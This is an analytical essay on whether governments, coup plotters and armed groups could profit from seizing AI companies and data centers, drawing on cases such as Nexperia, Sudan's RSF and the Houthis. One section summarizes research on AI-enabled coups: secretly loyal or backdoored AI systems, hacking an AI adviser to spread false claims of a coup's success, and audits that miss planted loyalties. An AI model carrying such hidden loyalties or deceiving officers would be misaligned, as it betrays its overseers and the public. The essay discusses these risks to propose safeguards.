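Researchers can credibly threaten to leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and within five days the board agreed to reinstate him. But those employees had somewhere to go, and a government could make leaving much harder.

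The values below are guesses, apart from the second row, which comes from the calculation above.

| Seizure | Likely *d* |
|---|---|
| Home government takes an AI company and most of the staff stay | 0.1–0.3 |
| Home government takes an AI company and the researchers leave | 0.6 in the first year, over 0.9 afterwards |
| Host government takes a foreign-owned data center for its own computing | 0.4–0.8 |
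| Host government takes an AI company's local sales office | Almost 1 |

The range for data centers is wide because so much depends on how well the host can replace the operators and their software.

### Nexperia

The closest recent case in a high-technology industry is Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and appliances. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which the government had last used in 1952. According to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the minister feared that Nexperia's chief executive was improperly moving money, technology and knowledge abroad. US officials had also warned in June that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if the chief executive, Wingtech's owner Zhang Xuezheng,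 stayed, according to court papers reported in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

The Dutch state didn't take ownership of Nexperia. Its order let the ministry block or reverse the company's decisions, according to *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025). In a separate case brought by company officials, a court suspended Zhang and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The shares still belong to a Wingtech subsidiary, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

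China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's packaging plants there, and carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda cut its yearly sales forecast from 3.62 million cars to 3.34 million, citing weak demand in Asia as well as the shortage, according to Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025). Honda estimated that chip shortages alone would cost it about 150 billion yen in profit, according to the trade site SemiMedia. That is about $1 billion, or half of Nexperia's annual revenue. A sensible estimate of *C* therefore has to include losses to other companies, which can be large even when the seized company is small.

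The minister suspended the order on 19 November 2025, after talks with China, but the court's measures stayed in force and the company split in two. Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 (Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026)). Its revenue had averaged $515 million a quarter in 2024, before the dispute. Without the Chinese units, it was $300 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Evertiq's *Nexperia redovisar starkt första kvartal* (2026)). It rose to $389 million by the third quarter, as the company added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines (Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026)).

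The European side's revenue was about 42% below the old average at first and 24% below it by the third quarter. These figures overstate the destruction, since the 2024 total includes business that the Chinese units may have kept. Both sides are now paying to build capacity that the other already has. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reports that the Chinese side said in August it had put together a domestic supply chain after 330 days without wafers from abroad.

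Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech had a net loss of 623 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier. It also reports that revenue fell 93%, though part of the drop came from Wingtech's sale of its phone-assembly business.

On 11 November 2026, the Dutch court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million if it did, and let the court-appointed officials look for outside investors. Wingtech accuses the officials of planning an "expropriation" that would leave it with a minority stake outside China. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that they deny this. Wingtech plans to appeal, and is suing in China for 8 billion yuan and the return of control.

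Measured by money alone, the intervention looks foolish, because the Dutch state gained no revenue. Its purpose was to keep chipmaking in Europe. The rule needs another term for this, *S*, the yearly value a government puts on security:

*d* < 1 − *t* − *C*/*V* + *S*/*V*

If *S* is 4 in the original example, the threshold rises from 0.7 to 1.1. The government would then intervene even if doing so destroyed everything, as long as the intervention kept the asset away from a rival. High values of *d* should therefore be a much stronger deterrent to governments that want money than to those that fear an enemy.

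### Command without ownership

The US government has shown that it can control whether an AI company's main products are on sale, without taking any of the company's shares. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. The government gained no income from the withdrawal. Lawfare, a legal publication, argued in October that the administration had in practice created a licensing system, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

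The US government had more difficulty forcing Anthropic to change its terms for military use. In February 2026, the Pentagon pressed the company to allow any lawful military use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. Instead, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1.4% of the $14 billion a year that Anthropic was then earning. Losing a customer of that size is a weak threat, although the supply-chain label could have cost Anthropic far more if it had driven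 away other government contractors.

The two episodes suggest that a government can stop an AI company's work more easily than it can direct it. A government can keep a model off the market without its developers' cooperation, but to adapt the model for a use they oppose, it needs their skill or someone else's.

Equity stakes are another way to get part of what seizure offers. In August 2025, the US government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A stake of share *s* raises the government's income from *tV* to

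[*t* + *s*(1 − *t*)]*V*

if the company pays out all its profit. In the example, a 10% stake raises the government's take from 2 to 2.8, and a 50% stake raises it to 6. Seizure then pays only if *d* is below 0.62 or 0.3. The more of a company a government owns, the less it gains by taking the rest.

Esberg and Perlman (2021) studied expropriations in developing countries from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments constrained by courts and legislatures made more use of forced sales and contract renegotiation. These methods are harder to identify and easier to justify than formal nationalization. The study did not include the United States, but the same incentives apply there. Counting formal nationalizations would therefore miss most of the control that Washington is likely to exercise over AI companies.

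### Foreign campuses and the oil precedent

A government that hosts a foreign company's data center is in a weaker position because it cannot control the main suppliers. If the Emirates seized Stargate UAE, which a local company is building, they would gain only the use of computing intended for OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft own much of their equipment in the Gulf, so a host government could take their hardware as well.

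The obsolescing bargain works differently for chips than for oil wells. Suppose a supplier delivers chips to a campus in four yearly batches, each earning 10 a year, and the host taxes those earnings at 20%. Seizure would destroy 60% of the value and end further deliveries. A host that seizes the campus after the first batch gets 4 a year, or 16 over four years. If it waits, it collects 2, 4, 6 and then 8 in tax, a total of 20. Once all four batches have arrived, seizure brings in 16 a year, compared with 8 in tax. The risk of seizure should therefore peak just after the last delivery the host expects.

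AI chips go out of date so quickly that a host that wants to stay competitive always needs another delivery. This gives the supplier's home government lasting leverage, but only while the host believes that good behavior will bring more chips. If Washington stopped all chip exports to a Gulf state for some other reason, the state would already have suffered the punishment for seizure. *C* would fall almost to zero, and the state would lose one of its main reasons not to take the chips already there.

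Software gives the home country a faster means of pressure, because a supplier can stop a customer's office work from another continent, which oil companies in the 1950s could not do. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the company. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court.

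*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies now selling "sovereign AI" to governments with the Western oil companies in the Middle East. Aramco described its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernize the country, much as NVIDIA describes its projects today. Anglo-Iranian, later BP, used complicated royalty formulas that helped it keep control of the profits. In the 1970s, new contracts gave host countries more formal authority, but many lacked the expertise to check what the companies were doing. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk when a country legally owns an AI data center but a foreign supplier can cut off the service.

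The comparison with oil has an important limit because AI companies bring the valuable technology with them. A host government in a dispute with foreign companies could withhold its oil from the world market, but it can't stop NVIDIA from selling chips to a neighboring country.

Still, the oil companies eventually lost most of their fields. Host governments watched one another's deals closely. According to the energy policy group SAIS ISEP, the Shah of Iran had just accepted new terms when the companies offered his Arab neighbors better ones, and he took complete control of operations in 1973. By then the producing countries had also trained their own engineers. NVIDIA's plans in Saudi Arabia include training government and university engineers, according to Yew and colleagues. The trainees will mostly learn to build and use models rather than repair server racks, but over a decade such programs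 could make a host much less dependent on foreign staff.

### Whether knowledge protects a company

Studies of past expropriations mostly support the idea that knowledge protects companies. *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments* found that in developing countries, foreign firms in mining and petroleum were more vulnerable than others. A 1987 study by Stephen Kobrin, cited by Eden and colleagues, found that manufacturers, especially high-technology ones, generally did not lose bargaining power to host governments after investing. In India between 1973 and 1985, foreign companies with more advanced technology were better at keeping their share of ownership over the long run. Mexico's bargaining power over foreign carmakers was greatest before they arrived, when they wanted access to its market. Once they had local suppliers and kept bringing new technology, the government needed them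 more.

But these companies had headquarters abroad and could withhold the next product from a government that mistreated them. A company doesn't have this protection against its home government. The US government can order NVIDIA not to supply a company's rivals or founders who have fled, and can use export controls to stop a company from moving its technology abroad. It can't easily force researchers to do good work, but it could raise their pay, and many might feel a duty to stay. China goes further. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Chinese authorities had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while reviewing its $2 billion sale to Meta. Manus had already moved its headquarters to Singapore.

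Automation could weaken the protection that remains. Suppose 90% of a company's value depends on its experts and 90% of them would leave after a seizure. If AI systems can do a share *a* of their work, then

*d* = 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − *a*) = 0.81(1 − *a*)

With no automation, *d* is 0.81, which is above the 0.7 threshold, so seizure isn't worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile once automation (*a*) passes about 14%. An AI company would also become more valuable as it grew, so a given loss from retaliation would matter less.

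The government has to control those AI systems, though. A home government could order the company to hand over the weights and the computing power to run them. A host government that seized a campus might find only encrypted files, while the owner ran the same automated researchers elsewhere. If much of the work can move by copying a file, a company can leave a hostile country without first persuading hundreds of people to emigrate, and it leaves behind mostly buildings and chips.

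## Data centers as a target in coups

Anyone who overthrows a government takes over its legal powers, including the power to give orders to AI companies, so coup leaders don't need to storm a data center to control it later. Storming one during the coup makes sense only if holding it would help the coup succeed, and most coups leave little time for that. In a military coup, officers remove the government by force or the threat of it, and they usually win or lose within hours or days. An executive coup is slower because a leader already in office removes the checks on their power, such as the courts and the legislature, one by one, as happened in Venezuela.

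### What coup-makers seize

In *Why Turkey's Coup d'État Failed*, the strategist Edward Luttwak (2016) advises plotters to seize the head of government first. They also have to immobilize any tanks, helicopters and jets outside the plot, or make sure they are too far away to intervene. Saudi Arabia bases army units far from its capital for this reason. Luttwak treats a coup as a kind of battle that the more competent side should win.

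In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers on both sides of a coup attempt want to avoid a civil war, so most of them back whichever side they expect to win. He compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Officers in Ghana told him that their own political views had little to do with which side they chose.

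A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an officer would lose *L* by ending up on the losing side, and values loyalty to the government at *B*. If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, backing it has an expected cost of *L*(1 − *p*). Backing the government costs *Lp* but brings *B*. The officer therefore backs the coup if

*p* > 1/2 + *B*/(2*L*)

If *L* is 10 and *B* is 2, the officer joins the coup once it seems more than 60% likely to succeed, despite preferring the government.

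Plotters seize broadcasters to raise *p*. They announce that they have already won, and if enough officers believe it, resistance stops and the announcement becomes true. Singh called such beliefs "self-fulfilling expectations" in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*. These expectations can also defeat a stronger force. During the 1991 Soviet coup, Boris Yeltsin's side had far fewer troops than the plotters but convinced people that the plotters' soldiers were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey and called off an attack on parliament.

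The historian Danny Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology (*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, 2017). Seven of the eight coups Singh studied in detail took place in Ghana. In Japan in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were starting to think the revolt would succeed. Then the emperor, whom the officers regarded as divine, ordered the army to put it down, and support for it collapsed. In the model, *B* had become at least as large as *L*, so no announcement of victory could have won those officers over.

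Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 also suggests that seizing one broadcaster is no longer enough for a coup. The plotters took the state broadcaster, the army's headquarters and the main transport routes in Istanbul and Ankara, according to DW's *Coup failure*. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan escaped the team sent to capture him by minutes, and spoke to the country by video call on a private channel. MERIP's *Turkey in a Tailspin* (2016) faults the plotters for not shutting down broadcast media, the internet and social media. Orbach doubts that anyone could silence every channel in a modern country.

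### Oil money and coups

Le Billon predicted coups where a concentrated resource lies near the center of power, but the best statistical evidence suggests that the army guarding the resource matters too. In *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?*, Nordvik (2019) found that oil price shocks promote coups in countries with mostly onshore oil and prevent them in countries with mostly offshore oil. The likely reason, according to Nordvik, is that rulers build up their armies when the oil is on land, and a large army can turn on the ruler. An earlier version of the paper (2014) covered 172 countries from 1900 to 2012.

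If that explanation is right, data centers should resemble offshore oil more closely. A gigawatt campus fits behind one fence, so it needs far fewer guards than an oil region with hundreds of wells and miles of pipeline. A Gulf ruler might add air defenses against strikes like Iran's, but missile crews are less useful than infantry for seizing a capital.

The risk of a coup also depends on timing. Langø, Bell and Wolford (2022), in *Oil discovery, oil production, and coups d’état*, studied coup attempts from 1980 to 2010. Oil revenue makes the state a bigger prize, but it also lets a ruler buy off rivals and guard against coups, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Coup attempts were most likely between an oil discovery and the arrival of revenue, when plotters could still act before the ruler got stronger. These attempts were also likely to fail.

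AI could create a similar period of danger. If a ruler orders a surveillance system or a drone force that will make coups much harder, rivals have a reason to act before it is ready. Their main target would be the ruler, though, since removing the ruler would give them the new system as well.

### What a data center could contribute in time

Plotters might want a data center to collect its revenue, to use it immediately, or to keep it from their opponents. The times below are rough guesses.

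| What the plotters want | How soon it could help | What they need besides the building |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Months | Customers who go on paying |
| The location of ministers and rival officers | Minutes to hours | Logins to a surveillance system already in use |
| Messages to officers and the public | Minutes to hours | Control of accounts, phone networks or broadcasters |
| Military planning | Hours to days | Up-to-date intelligence, and officers who trust the advice |
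| AI labor to run ministries | Weeks to months | Working software and access to government records |
| Denial to opponents | Minutes to hours | Control of the backup sites too |

A data center's revenue would come far too late to help a coup succeed. If each H100-equivalent earned $1 an hour, Colossus 2 would bring in about $35 million a day, but only if its customers kept paying whoever held the building. AI also offers less revenue than oil so far. At the same rate, the 2 million H100-equivalents projected for Stargate UAE would earn $17.5 billion a year, roughly 3% of the Emirates' economic output, whereas oil was worth 45% of Iraq's.

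Surveillance could help plotters much sooner. The Turkish plotters might have found Erdoğan with a system that tracked phones and faces. But they would have needed logins, which the site's owner could have revoked from elsewhere. Wiping the servers to get around this could take longer than most coups last, and it would erase the records the plotters wanted.

Coup plotters wouldn't need to seize a large data center for military planning or for writing announcements. Two servers can run a leading open model, so they could bring their own.

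Plotters could quickly deny a government the use of a data center, but it would be hard to do so thoroughly. The biggest AI campuses don't carry a government's phone calls or television broadcasts, and large online services usually keep copies of their data at several sites. Plotters also depend on the networks they might want to shut down. Some of the officers in Turkey's 2016 coup attempt coordinated over WhatsApp. Ordering phone companies to cut service would do more to isolate a government than sending soldiers to an AI campus, but plotters would need to convince the companies that they had the authority to give that order.

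Slower uses of data centers, such as earning revenue from AI, surveillance and automating ministries, matter more in an executive coup, which can take years and so give a president time to benefit from them. But a president can usually get these benefits through contracts, regulation or a legal takeover.

### Plotters who already have access

The most detailed study of AI and coups is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. They are concerned with AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when they published it, and they expect the likeliest plotters to be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They identify three dangers:

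- **Singular loyalty:** AI systems that replace soldiers or officials could openly obey one leader.
- **Secret loyalty:** AI systems could appear to serve an institution while working for someone else.
- **Exclusive access:** A few people could have far better AI for hacking, strategy or weapons design than everyone else.

People who already have authority over AI systems can exploit all three without capturing anything. In one of the study's scenarios, a president insists that military robots obey the commander in chief, and the designers never decide what the robots should do if an order is illegal. In another, the head of an AI company has its systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors, some of which later control weapons. Other plotters hack military systems or build up a force in secret, and they don't storm a data center either.

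In the study's closest equivalent to seizing a radio station, plotters hack an AI adviser that most officers use and make it tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This fits Singh's theory well because it changes what officers expect their colleagues to do. The plotters need to control the adviser's answers, and seizing one of the data centers that run it might only alert everyone.

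They may not need to control many weapons either. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup in 1981. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson argues that secret control of 10% of an automated force could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Hacking an automated force also gains the attacker more than most attacks do. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, a cyberattack can disable a country's military power or give the attacker control of it. By Ross's arithmetic, taking over the government's drones changes the gap between the sides by twice as much as disabling them.

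*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a general analysis of AI risks, argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish a catastrophe, and that anyone predicting one must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues explain that a leader could replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused with AI. But this depends on governments handing over those jobs before they have worked out whom the AI should obey. One reader of their study was just as worried about outside hackers, who might outnumber the people with authorized access. Another pointed out that a cynical leader could respond to the risk by putting allies in charge of AI companies.

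Evidence from 2026 makes two of the dangers, secret loyalties and exclusive access, look more realistic. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that outside tests rarely detected secret loyalties deliberately planted in test models, although checks of the training data did. Exclusive access already exists in a limited form. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model, which can find and exploit software flaws on its own, to its staff, a small group of customers, and partners that would use it to repair important software. The restriction gave defenders time to prepare, but it also let one company decide who could use the model to defend themselves.

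### When AI runs the state

Physical control of data centers would matter more if AI did most of a government's work. Today, soldiers who hold a ministry still need its staff. In the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular it handed back power, because it couldn't run the country without everyone else's cooperation. A faction that held the machines running the army, the tax office and the police might not need that cooperation.

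Physical control of a data center could be decisive if two factions both claimed to be the lawful government. Credentials normally determine who can use a data center, but the company operating it would then have to decide whose credentials to accept. Soldiers on the site could force the staff to choose their side, or cut the power if the staff refused. The capture would also influence officers elsewhere, who might conclude that the faction holding the data center was bound to win.

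The number of sites a faction would need to seize depends on how much spare capacity the government has. Suppose the government's AI runs on *n* sites of equal capacity, any *k* of which can carry the whole load, and each site has its own copy of the software and data. A faction needs *k* sites to run the government, and *n* − *k* + 1 to stop anyone else from running it.

| Total sites (*n*) | Sites that can carry the load (*k*) | Sites needed to run the government | Sites needed to stop others | Could two factions both run one? |
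|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Yes |

Spare capacity protects a government against a power cut or a missile, but it also reduces the share of sites a faction has to capture. If there are five sites and any two can carry the load, two rival governments could each have working machines. The contest might then last much longer than an ordinary coup, long enough for the slower uses of a data center to matter.

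No government seems close to depending on AI this heavily, and human officials could still take back some of the work in an emergency. The danger would grow as those officials left and nobody remembered how to do their jobs. Designers of such a system should therefore ask early who could physically switch it off, as well as who has permission to use it.

### Safeguards against capture

Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. But plotters can also succeed by stopping the government from responding, and a rule that requires every official's approval would let any one of them block the use of military AI against a coup. If each of five officials independently has a 10% chance of joining a plot, the chance that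 all five join is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one joins is about 41%.

| Who has to approve an order | Chance that plotters can give orders | Chance that plotters can block orders |
|---|---|---|
| One particular official | 10% | 10% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five officials to agree almost rules out misuse, but it makes it easy for plotters to immobilize loyal forces, as Luttwak advises. A majority rule is a better compromise. It still fails if a president can replace three of the officials with allies, and the officials' choices won't be independent if each is trying to guess which side will win.

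Rules for the AI systems involve a similar tradeoff. A military AI that refuses all orders when the law is unclear can't help plotters, but it can't defend the government either. The plotters might then need only a few loyal machines or soldiers to succeed.

Using several AI providers makes it harder for one secret loyalty or software flaw to affect the whole government. Davidson and colleagues warn that this protection fails if all the providers build on the same company's AI. The choice of providers is also narrow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. Providers can also share a data center. SpaceXAI and Anthropic both use Colossus 2, so a government that bought AI from both could still depend partly on one site. To avoid this, it would have to check where each provider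 runs its models and require separate locations.

Companies can limit what a captor would find in a data center. For research, some keep versions of their models that lack the usual safety training and may help with almost any request. Davidson and colleagues suggest making such versions only when a particular test needs them, and perhaps deleting them afterwards. A captor with time and skill could still retrain an ordinary model to stop refusing, but the coup might be over before the retraining was finished. Davidson and colleagues also suggest recording a digital fingerprint of each model's weights and storing it in several places. If loyal forces retook a site, engineers could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered the weights. It wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty that was already in the model when the company recorded the fingerprint.

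Guards under a separate command would make it harder for one general to take an important site. If the army protects the capital and the interior ministry's police protect the data centers, plotters need to win over or defeat both. But the police might surrender if they believed the rest of the country had already accepted the coup. Creating a separate force can also provoke the army into acting before it is ready, much as plotters act before oil money arrives. Even loyal guards protect only the building, and an administrator with valid credentials could give the plotters control of its machines from hundreds of miles away.

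## Whether rebels and armed groups could profit

Coup-makers would need a data center for days at most, but rebels can hold territory for years, long enough to earn money from it. *When rebels govern oil* (Ahram, 2022) notes that rebels can seldom keep oil wells producing themselves and often steal oil in transit or extort money from oil companies instead. An armed group that captured an AI data center would have four main ways to profit.

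| Way to earn | What the group needs | Main obstacle at an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Running it | Power, technicians and buyers | Customers leave and spare parts run out |
| Selling the parts | Trucks and a route to a buyer | Many chips need matching boards and cooling |
| Taxing the operators | A company that would rather pay than leave | The company can take the chips away |
| Ransoming it | An owner who can't do without it | Other sites may take over its work |

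### The data centers in Khartoum

The best-documented test comes from Sudan, where the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), have been at war since April 2023. By February 2024 the RSF held the main data centers of all three mobile operators, Zain, MTN and Sudani, according to Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan*. Zain's managing director, Al-Fateh Erwa, said the RSF had until then let the company's technicians work normally. It had even allowed them to restore service in Nyala, a city in the western region of Darfur.

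The mobile networks Sudani and MTN went down on 2 February and Zain a few days later, according to Dabanga's *Communications blackout*. Civil society groups said in a statement carried by allAfrica that RSF soldiers had ordered engineers at gunpoint to cut service, and had brought their own technicians to check that the engineers complied. Erwa says in Sudan Tribune's *RSF shut down Sudan's telecoms network* (2024) that the RSF turned off the generators that powered Zain's central database. Nearly 30 million people lost their connections, according to Geeska's *Starlink on the ruins of Sudan's networks* (2026). Many Sudanese relied on mobile banking to buy food, and in parts of Khartoum the commission for turning a bank transfer into cash reached 30%.

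Four industry sources told Reuters that RSF soldiers had threatened the telecoms blackout unless engineers restored service in RSF-controlled Darfur, which had been offline for months (Reuters, *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout*, 2024). The RSF blamed the army for the Darfur outage. Telecom officials blamed war damage, lack of fuel and dangerous working conditions.

The telecom regulator blamed the RSF for cutting the networks. The RSF denied it and accused the regulator of siding with the army. The Committee to Protect Journalists could not determine who was responsible (CPJ (2024)). The RSF's denial is hard to believe, since it held the buildings and Zain's director described how it had stopped the generators. Its motive is less certain, and a former Zain engineer told Dabanga that he didn't believe the story about a threat over Darfur.

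None of these accounts mentions a demand for money. A Sudanese economist, Ahmed Ben Omer, told Global Voices that the RSF wanted to stop the taxes that telecom companies paid to the government (*Starlink in Sudan*, 2024). If so, the blackout served only to deny the government revenue. If the RSF instead wanted service in Darfur, it was using the data centers as leverage, not as a source of income.

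The RSF's leverage didn't last, because Sudani and Zain each set up a new data center in Port Sudan, an army-held city near where the country's undersea cables land. Global Voices puts the delays at one week for Sudani and three for Zain. Service was patchy at first, and MTN was still down at the end of March, according to the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *ETC Situation Report #16* (2024). Darfur was also still having long blackouts, so the RSF apparently didn't get what it had demanded. It kept its leverage mainly over people in its own territory. As late as August 2024, it was refusing to let the companies restore normal service in Khartoum and Gezira states.

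Damage to Sudani still came to more than $70 million, including the loss of a data center that hosted government systems, a company executive told CGTN (2026). The RSF may not have gained the data either. It boasted in a video that Sudatel's data center held files from the interior ministry, the civil registry and several banks, but a technology expert quoted in Dabanga's *RSF seize Sudan telecoms, data safety in question* pointed out that holding the building doesn't necessarily give access to the data.

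The RSF did make money from communications, by selling and taxing satellite internet terminals. Smugglers brought in Starlink dishes from the United Arab Emirates through Chad and other neighboring countries. Geeska reports that the RSF dominated the black market, where dishes sold for about $2,500, roughly five times the official price, and that in some areas it taxed each dish $500 a year. Internet cafés charged two or three dollars an hour. A dish is much easier to loot than the network it replaced, because it fits in the back of a pickup and works without a data center in Khartoum.

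### How much an owner would pay

Sudan suggests a limit on ransoms. If an outage costs the owner *L* a day, and a replacement takes *T* days and costs *K*, the owner should pay at most

*R* = *LT* + *K*

With *L* = 1 and *K* = 20, the limit is 27 if replacement takes a week and 385 if it takes a year. The RSF's opponents could replace the essential equipment in weeks, so removing its threat was worth fairly little to them.

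For a large AI campus, *K* could be enormous. Colossus 2 has about $32 billion of servers and networking equipment, so in principle a group that threatened to burn it could demand billions. But the group would have to hold the site against an army while it negotiated, then get away with the money. Attacking power lines and fiber is a more practical form of extortion, because a group can threaten the site from a distance and avoid a siege.

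### Networks that rebels can run

The Houthis in Yemen have earned a steady income from a captured telecom network. In 2014 they took the capital, Sanaa, along with the national telecom company and its servers. Several private operators moved their headquarters to Aden, where the recognized government is based, but their equipment stayed behind. Companies with identical names now run it under managers the Houthis chose, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025).

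The panel conservatively estimates that international calls alone bring in $20 million a month, including calls by people in government-held areas. That is $240 million a year, yet the panel puts revenue for the whole sector at about 150 billion rials, or $92 million, presumably also a year. The exchange rate may explain part of the gap, because the panel used the rate in Aden. At the rate in Houthi areas, 535 rials to the dollar, 150 billion rials is about $280 million. The New Arab's *How the Houthis control Yemen's key digital infrastructure* (2026) cites estimates of more than $1 billion a year, including taxes and license fees.

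Even the lowest of these figures is a large sum for an armed group, and the Houthis can collect it because the recognized government has not built a substitute. The government's rival service, Aden Net, never grew into a full telecom company. A researcher told The New Arab that independent infrastructure would take about a year to build, and blamed the delay partly on a lack of political decisions. International telecom bodies still deal with the equipment that works, regardless of who controls it.

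Houthi control of the telecom network has also made it a target. The Houthi telecom ministry reports 2,764 airstrikes on the sector and $6.27 billion in losses since 2015, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Houthi authorities claim USD 6.26 billion in telecom losses* (2026). The ministry has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

An AI data center would suit this business poorly. Someone calling a number in Sanaa has to use the Sanaa network, but a company that wants answers from an AI model can use a data center in another country. A captor would have a similar monopoly only over computing that had to stay in the country, such as a government's records system.

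### Taxing the people who run it

An armed group can profit from a network it can't run by taxing the company that runs it. In Somalia, the Islamist group al-Shabaab lets the largest telecom company, Hormuud, keep equipment in its territory in return for taxes, and sometimes protects it, according to the African Security Network's *Zakat, prélèvement de taxe et extorsion* (2026). The group's fighters also use the network. In November and December 2023, more than a dozen bombings in and around Mogadishu hit Hormuud's offices, towers and vehicles and killed at least three employees. Analysts think the company had refused to pay (ADF, *Dismantling al-Shabaab Finances a Tough Task for Somalia*, 2024).

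A UN panel put al-Shabaab's total income for 2023 at more than $150 million, according to EUAA's *Repercussions for refusing to pay 'taxes' to Al-Shabaab* (2025). The figure covers everything the group taxes, so it doesn't show how much came from telecoms.

Families of American soldiers accused the South African operator MTN of paying al-Qaeda and the Taliban more than $100 million to spare its towers in Afghanistan (TechAfrica News, *MTN faces new allegations of aiding militants*, 2020). A US judge moved to dismiss the original suit in 2021 (McLeod, *US judge moves to dismiss MTN terrorism complaint*, 2021), but by March 2025 the company was involved in five cases under the US Anti-Terrorism Act (FPRI, *US Anti-Terrorism Cases Against MTN Group Put Multinationals in Peril*, 2025). MTN later disclosed a grand jury investigation and said it had not been accused of wrongdoing in that inquiry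 (bne IntelliNews, *South African mobile operator MTN says US government probing it*).

Armed groups can easily tax mobile operators because the operators need hundreds of unguarded towers near their customers and would lose those customers if they left. An AI data center can serve people on another continent, so its owner has less reason to stay and pay. If the big American cloud companies did pay, they would also risk lawsuits like those MTN faced.

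In eastern Myanmar, militias have found tenants with more reason to stay. The US Treasury sanctioned the Karen National Army in May 2025, accusing it of leasing land to scam compounds, selling them electricity and providing security. These compounds hold trafficked workers who defraud people online, and they need a place where the police won't come. An AI company would rent from a militia mainly if it too had something to hide, such as smuggled chips or stolen weights. The compounds might themselves be customers for AI, since an open model running on a few servers can write convincing messages in many languages.

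### Oil at each stage of the supply chain

Islamic State earned much more from oil than Ross's definition of an unlootable resource would lead one to expect. Quy-Toan Do and colleagues (2018) used satellite images to estimate that the group's fields produced about 56,000 barrels a day in late 2014, falling to 16,000 in 2016. The group sold much of the crude at the wells to independent traders, who collected it in their own trucks. It could sell oil without tankers, export terminals or recognition abroad, as long as somebody nearby would buy crude at a discount.

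*Oil-Fueled Insurgencies* (Ocakli and Scotch, 2017) compares Islamic State with the MEND rebels in Nigeria's Niger Delta and argues that looting depends on who controls the ground at each stage of the supply chain. Insurgents tend to loot oil where it is extracted and refined in areas they hold, and in transit in contested areas. Looting is rare where the state is in control, but corruption allows some to continue. MEND tapped pipelines, and Ahram notes that it also paid Nigerian officials for export permits.

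Computing can be looted at one fewer stage than oil. Insurgents on contested ground could hijack a truckload of chips, much as they would hijack a fuel tanker. But once the chips are running, their output travels through fiber as encrypted data, so tapping the fiber yields nothing to sell, unlike tapping a pipeline for oil that any driver can burn. Insurgents who hold the site could try to sell its output directly, as Islamic State did with oil at the wells, but they would need a good connection to distant buyers, not just trucks lining up at the gate.

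### Cryptocurrency mining

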